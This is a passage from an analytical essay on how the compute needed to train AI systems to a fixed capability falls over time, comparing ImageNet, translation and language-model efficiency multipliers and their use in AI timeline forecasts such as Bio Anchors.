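The yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a target score shows no steady trend as the target rises. The median fall is 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by Scher's judgement of each row gives the 60-fold figure in Scher's title. A single model can greatly change the result for a row. At a score of 10, the result ranges from barely any progress to a ten-million-fold fall each year, depending on which record-setting model is left out. At 45, the trend line begins with Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched that score about a week later with far less, but as Scher says, algorithms didn't improve tenfold in that week.

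At the easiest targets, the starting compute comes from a model far larger than the target requires. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model in the data to reach the targets of 5, 10, 15 and 20, because weaker predecessors lack a compute estimate or a score. ResNet-50 was similarly larger than it needed to be for AlexNet-level accuracy.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, argued in the comments that the result was due to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models that used unusually large amounts of compute. Scher repeated the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44-fold and the same 16-fold median. Shah then withdrew that claim but still objected more broadly that a method whose results range so widely is unreliable. He also thought the figures were too high, because newer models are more likely to be trained for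 the benchmarks and to use extra compute for reasoning when they answer. But he agreed that threefold a year is too low an estimate of how fast the compute needed to reach a given level falls once some model has reached it. Scher made one correction after Epoch AI pointed out that its capability index requires at least four benchmark scores per model, not two.

The rate at which prices fall varies more with the target. Scher also cites Epoch AI's 2025 work, which found that prices fell by factors of 9, 40 and 900 per year at three capability levels, and he reports that two studies found faster falls at higher levels. In his own table, price declines get faster up to a score of 40 and then slow. But the rows cover different periods. The record for a score of 5 begins in November 2022, while those for scores from 30 to 40 cover about eleven months from September 2024. The rapid fall at 40 could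 therefore reflect the date as much as the difficulty.

### What the ImageNet comparisons hold fixed

Unlike FLOP counts, token prices also depend on chips, competition and profit margins. An answer can also be expensive even when each token is cheap, because reasoning models write many more tokens. In another 2025 study, which Scher quotes, Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of reaching a given benchmark performance and found that it fell 5- to 10-fold a year. When they compared only open models and removed the effect of falling hardware prices, the decline was about threefold a year.

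Another difference is that Hernandez and Brown kept the training data fixed, whereas language-model developers keep changing theirs. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a September 2026 experiment that combined model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer text reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The yearly rate for both together compounds to about 15-fold over six years, about a third of the product of the separate gains, so these improvements don't simply multiply either.

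The value of the training text may also depend on scale. Small models benefit from careful filtering because they can learn only a limited amount, but large models may do better with more text of lower average quality. In the experiment, the Pile, a broad collection including scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the small collection used for 2019, but the experimenters expect it to do better at larger scales. If so, the two collections' curves would cross, as some networks' curves do in vision.

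Hernandez and Brown's comparisons include nothing like distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. The apparent gain of more than thirtyfold comes from leaving out the compute that trained BERT. The gain also depends on the target, because distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a performance level only after a larger model has reached it.

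## Which target suits which use of the number?

People use efficiency multipliers to answer two questions. The first is how quickly the compute needed to train an existing AI capability falls, which requires a fixed target that some system has already reached. The second is how much algorithmic progress improves the most capable systems, which requires a target that rises as those systems improve. The 44-fold gain and its 16-month halving time measure the fall in compute for AlexNet-level image classifiers. Researchers and forecasters have also used them to answer the second question, for which they are poorly suited.

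### When an existing capability becomes affordable

Suppose a university group can afford a hundredth of the compute that a certain result takes today. The cost must halve 6.6 times (log₂ 100) before the group can repeat the result. With a halving time of 16 months that takes almost nine years, and with the nine months that Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it takes five. Chips improve in the meantime, and the two rates add:

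1 / combined halving time = 1 / algorithmic halving time + 1 / hardware halving time

If the price of an operation halves every 24 months, the combined halving time is 9.6 months in the first case and 6.5 months in the second. The wait falls to 5.3 years and 3.6 years, respectively.

The right target here is the level the person asking needs. A company that wants 92.9% top-5 accuracy should use the rate measured at that level. A government worried about a dangerous capability should use the level at which it becomes dangerous, even if no benchmark has a threshold there. A multiplier always exists, because some system has already reached the target. But the first system to reach it may be much larger than necessary, in which case the savings over the first few years look too large.

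A fixed target is a poor guide to who can keep up with the leading developers. Hernandez and Brown mention a 2019 proposal that governments pay for more computing power at universities, because the largest training runs had become expensive. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute needed to train an AlexNet-level classifier fell 25-fold, but the compute used in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold. Universities could repeat the 2012 result with far less compute and still fall further behind. Better algorithms also help the largest developers, who can use the compute they save to train a more capable model.

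Researchers still use fixed targets in work about the frontier. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model whether AI could keep speeding up its own development. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability. Their simplest example uses the loss of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that is now far behind the frontier. They say better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match that loss 700-fold by 2026, which means it halved about every nine months. They also say a fuller account would include practical capabilities and the effect of scale, and they calibrate their own model with Epoch AI's index of capabilities instead.

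### Effective compute at the frontier

Hernandez and Brown applied their own multiplier to the frontier when they estimated the growth of effective compute between 2012 and 2018:

7.5 million = 300,000 (growth in physical compute) × 25 (efficiency multiplier)

The 300,000 comes from *AI and Compute*, a 2018 OpenAI analysis of the largest training runs. The 25 is ShuffleNet v2's multiplier at AlexNet-level accuracy. Hernandez and Brown also split the 300,000 into hardware and spending. At one doubling every two years, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 8 over the six years, which leaves about 37,500 for bigger budgets and running more chips at once.

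Taken literally, the product means that the largest budget of 2018 could train 7.5 million times as many AlexNet-level classifiers as the largest budget of 2012. Hernandez and Brown have a more useful quantity in mind, which is how much more efficient it was to train the leading systems of 2018 than it would have been to scale up 2012 models to match them. Scaling up can include more compute, weights and data, and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that". They first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge amount of compute, but nobody can observe that.

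Their definition sets the target at the level of the best systems of 2018, but they measured the multiplier of 25 at a level reached in 2012. The multipliers at these two levels are equal only if the old and new compute curves stay parallel between them. Even within image classification, AlexNet has no multiplier at ResNet-50-level accuracy because it doesn't reach that level. Extra data, which the definition allows, might raise AlexNet's maximum accuracy, but the ImageNet measurements can't show by how much.

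Hernandez and Brown call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper, and they defend its two factors separately. For the 300,000, they restrict the claim to training runs close to the largest size seen in 2018, so the figure applies by definition. For the 25, they argue that it is probably too low. They found faster progress in other fields:

| Task and target | Newer system | Efficiency multiplier | Period | Halving time |
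| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation, at the level of Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61 | 3 years | 6 months |
| Translation, at the level of GNMT | Transformer | 9 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go, at the level of AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8 | 1 year | 4 months |
| The video game Dota 2, at the level of OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five, retrained | 5 | 2 months | 25 days |

The two game results are weak evidence because each covers a short period and reflects the work of one research group. OpenAI Five's original training also used more compute because the game's makers changed its rules about every two weeks. But Hernandez and Brown argue that Go would need only a further threefold gain over five years to overtake image classification, and Dota a further fivefold gain.

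The efficiency gain in translation is larger. Seq2Seq, a 2014 system, used about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP. Three years later, the Transformer matched its performance a fifth of the way through a training run of 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, using about 61 times less compute. If that rate had held for six years, the efficiency multiplier would have been about 3,700 and effective compute would have grown about 1.1 billion-fold. The choice of task alone can therefore change the estimate by a factor of 150.

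They also argue that the factor of 25 leaves out the gain from creating new capabilities. Both arguments suggest that the true factor was larger, but neither gives its size. Hernandez and Brown picked tasks with heavy investment and widely recognised progress, and they accept that the same ideas might bring only small gains in some kinds of reasoning. The 7.5 million is best read as a rough figure, probably too low for fields like translation.

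### The 16-month figure in AI forecasts

The 16-month halving time became an input to one of the best-known forecasts of advanced AI. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. She pictured this as AI able to do almost everything people can do when working remotely. Her report, usually called Bio Anchors, used biological comparisons such as the human brain to estimate the training compute required, then estimated when a developer could afford it. According to Scott Alexander's summary, *Biological Anchors* (2022), she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

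Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's paper but slowed their rate to a halving time of two to three years, for two reasons. ImageNet is a narrow task that many researchers could optimise directly, whereas nobody could yet optimise the training of a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Hernandez and Brown, by contrast, had argued that their figure understated progress at the frontier.

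Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that Cotra's low estimate of efficiency growth was the forecast's most damaging error. Cotra assumed that training becomes about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI later estimated 3.0 times. Together with differences in physical compute, the higher estimate raises yearly growth in effective compute from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold. With Epoch AI's figures, Tom Davidson's later version of the model puts human-level AI in 2030 instead of 2043.

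Alexander attributes the gap between annual gains of 1.3 and 3.0 times to the choice of target. He writes that AlexNet was an easy task and that progress on hard tasks can look ten times as fast. The numbers support this only in part. Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months is a gain of 1.7 times a year, so Cotra's adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The rest could reflect the difference between images and language as much as the difficulty of the target. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, fitted to image classifiers, gives a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% top-1 accuracy. This is a gain of almost 3.0 times a year on a target about as easy as AlexNet's. Alexander's tenfold difference comes almost entirely from the formula's result at 88%, close to the highest accuracy it allows.

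Cotra moved her median to 2040 in *two year update on my personal ai timelines* (2022). The reasons she ranks highest are that she now thought AI would only have to automate most AI research, and that this might not require training on very long tasks. In the comments, one reader asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, since newer data reportedly suggested every year. Another replied that they could find only one source on this, Hernandez and Brown's paper.

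Alexander also quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research. Hobbhahn argues that the range of dates in Bio Anchors was too narrow because the report used a single fixed value for the rate of algorithmic progress. A distribution of rates would have shown how much the dates depended on this input.

Current forecasters have more estimates to choose from, mostly for language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about fourfold a year. That rate would produce a gain of about 1,000-fold over five years, compared with about 240-fold at Epoch AI's rate.

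### Yudkowsky's 50-fold objection

A different criticism had come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imagined argument between him and earlier forecasters, ending with Open Philanthropy. In it he runs Cotra's halving time backwards. Between 2006, when deep learning was just beginning, and 2021, her rate implies that AI became about 50 times more efficient. If so, the methods of 2006 should be able to match any result of 2021 with 50 times the compute. He draws out two consequences that he considers absurd:

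- Methods from before the Transformer could match GPT-2 with only about twice its compute.
- Methods from 2006 could play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the program that beat top professionals.

The objection still applies if we assume faster progress. The gain over those 15 years is about 2,400-fold with a halving time of 16 months, and about a million-fold with nine months. But if the methods of 2006 level off below the results of 2021, they can't match those results with any amount of compute.

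Hernandez and Brown measured how much less compute new networks need to reach an old accuracy, not how much compute old networks would need to reach a new one. They "waited for the capability to be demonstrated before measuring progress". Cotra also treated steady progress separately from breakthroughs that make an impossible training run feasible.

This reply justifies the measurement but not its use in the forecast. Cotra needed to know how fast the compute required to train a transformative model would fall. Nobody had trained one, so her target was above anything that existing methods had reached, where a rate measured at AlexNet-level accuracy is least reliable. Yudkowsky's objection is right about that use, but it does not refute the claim that training an AlexNet-level classifier came to take 44 times less compute.

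Evidence on the first of his two examples has since appeared. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that at 2017 compute levels a modern Transformer is about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design. The estimate extrapolates from a line fitted to much smaller models and includes some improvements made after 2017. Even so, 77 is far more than 2. Because the ratio is finite, this example may show that the old method needs much more compute, rather than that it cannot do the task.

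In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended the forecast on other grounds, as a soft upper bound on when a transformative model will arrive. By the time someone can afford to train one by a known, expensive route, someone may already have taken that route or found a cheaper one. If the forecast assumes too slow a rate of progress, the bound is later than necessary but still valid. The argument assumes that the expensive route would work, which Yudkowsky doubted and Karnofsky thought probable.

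### What the choice is worth over five years

A halving time of *h* months gives a gain of 2^(60/h) over five years. The last column below applies each gain to a hypothetical training run that costs $10 million today, assuming hardware prices don't change.

| Halving time | Where it comes from | Gain over five years | Cost of the run after five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 months | Middle of Cotra's range | 4 | $2.5 million |
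| 16 months | Measured at AlexNet-level accuracy | 13 | $740,000 |
| 9 months | Average from the fitted formula | about 100 | $100,000 |
| 5.35 months | Fitted formula at 84% top-1 | about 2,400 | $4,200 |
| 0.67 months | Fitted formula at 88% top-1 | about 10^27 | meaningless |

With a 13-fold efficiency gain, a well-funded university department could pay for the run. With a 100-fold gain a small company could, and with a 2,400-fold gain so could many individuals. A rule that applied only to training runs above a fixed amount of compute would stop covering a given capability much sooner if the larger gains were right. The rate in the last row could not continue for five years.

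The rows differ in method as well as accuracy target. The step from 13 to 100 comes mainly from the method, since the nine-month average isn't tied to any particular accuracy. Statistical uncertainty matters even more, because the 95% interval around the nine-month figure allows a five-year gain anywhere from 5-fold to about 120,000-fold.

The starting year also affects the gain when the target is close to the ceiling. The 2,400-fold figure assumes a constant halving time of 5.35 months, but in the fitted formula, progress at 84% slows as the ceiling rises further above that target. The published coefficients give a gain at 84% of about 5,600-fold from 2012 to 2017 and about 1,450-fold from 2017 to 2022.

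Of these figures, 13 is the best supported for a plan about AlexNet-level classifiers. None of them is adequate alone for a frontier forecast, and a forecaster should use a wide range of rates throughout the calculation.

### What to report with a multiplier

A multiplier is much easier to use correctly when researchers publish it for at least two targets, one that the old method reaches comfortably and one near its best accuracy. If the two multipliers are similar, a reader can apply them with some confidence to targets in between. If they differ, the reader knows not to apply either one to a harder task.

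The whole curve of training compute against accuracy is better still, and learning curves are an easier substitute. Hernandez and Brown ask researchers to publish a learning curve with every new network, along with its training compute. Later researchers could then read off the compute needed to reach any accuracy without retraining an old network in modern code.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* replaces the single multiplier with a function f(C). If the old method reaches some performance with compute C, the new one reaches it with C / f(C). The function suits questions about scale because a reader can look up the gain at a given compute budget. Since the target is always a performance the old method achieved, f(C) has a value at every budget but doesn't cover targets the old method can't reach.

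Researchers therefore need to report the ceiling separately, as the highest accuracy the baseline reached, with its training recipe and data. They should also give the dates of both methods, because a multiplier without a period has no halving time, and rates from different periods may differ for reasons unrelated to the target. Here is how the main ImageNet comparisons look in that form:

| Target (top-5) | Baseline and its highest accuracy | Newer network | Period | Efficiency multiplier |
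| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 79.1% | AlexNet, 79.0% | EfficientNet-b0 | June 2012 to May 2019 | 44 |
| 79.1% | ResNet-50, 92.8% | EfficientNet-b0 | December 2015 to May 2019 | 20 |
| 92.9% | AlexNet, 79.0% | EfficientNet-b1 | June 2012 to May 2019 | none, target not reached |
| 92.9% | ResNet-50, 92.8% | EfficientNet-b1 | December 2015 to May 2019 | about 7 |

The highest accuracies are from Hernandez and Brown's retrained copies. The second column is a warning that the 44 and the 7 both come from the flat end of the baseline's learning curve.
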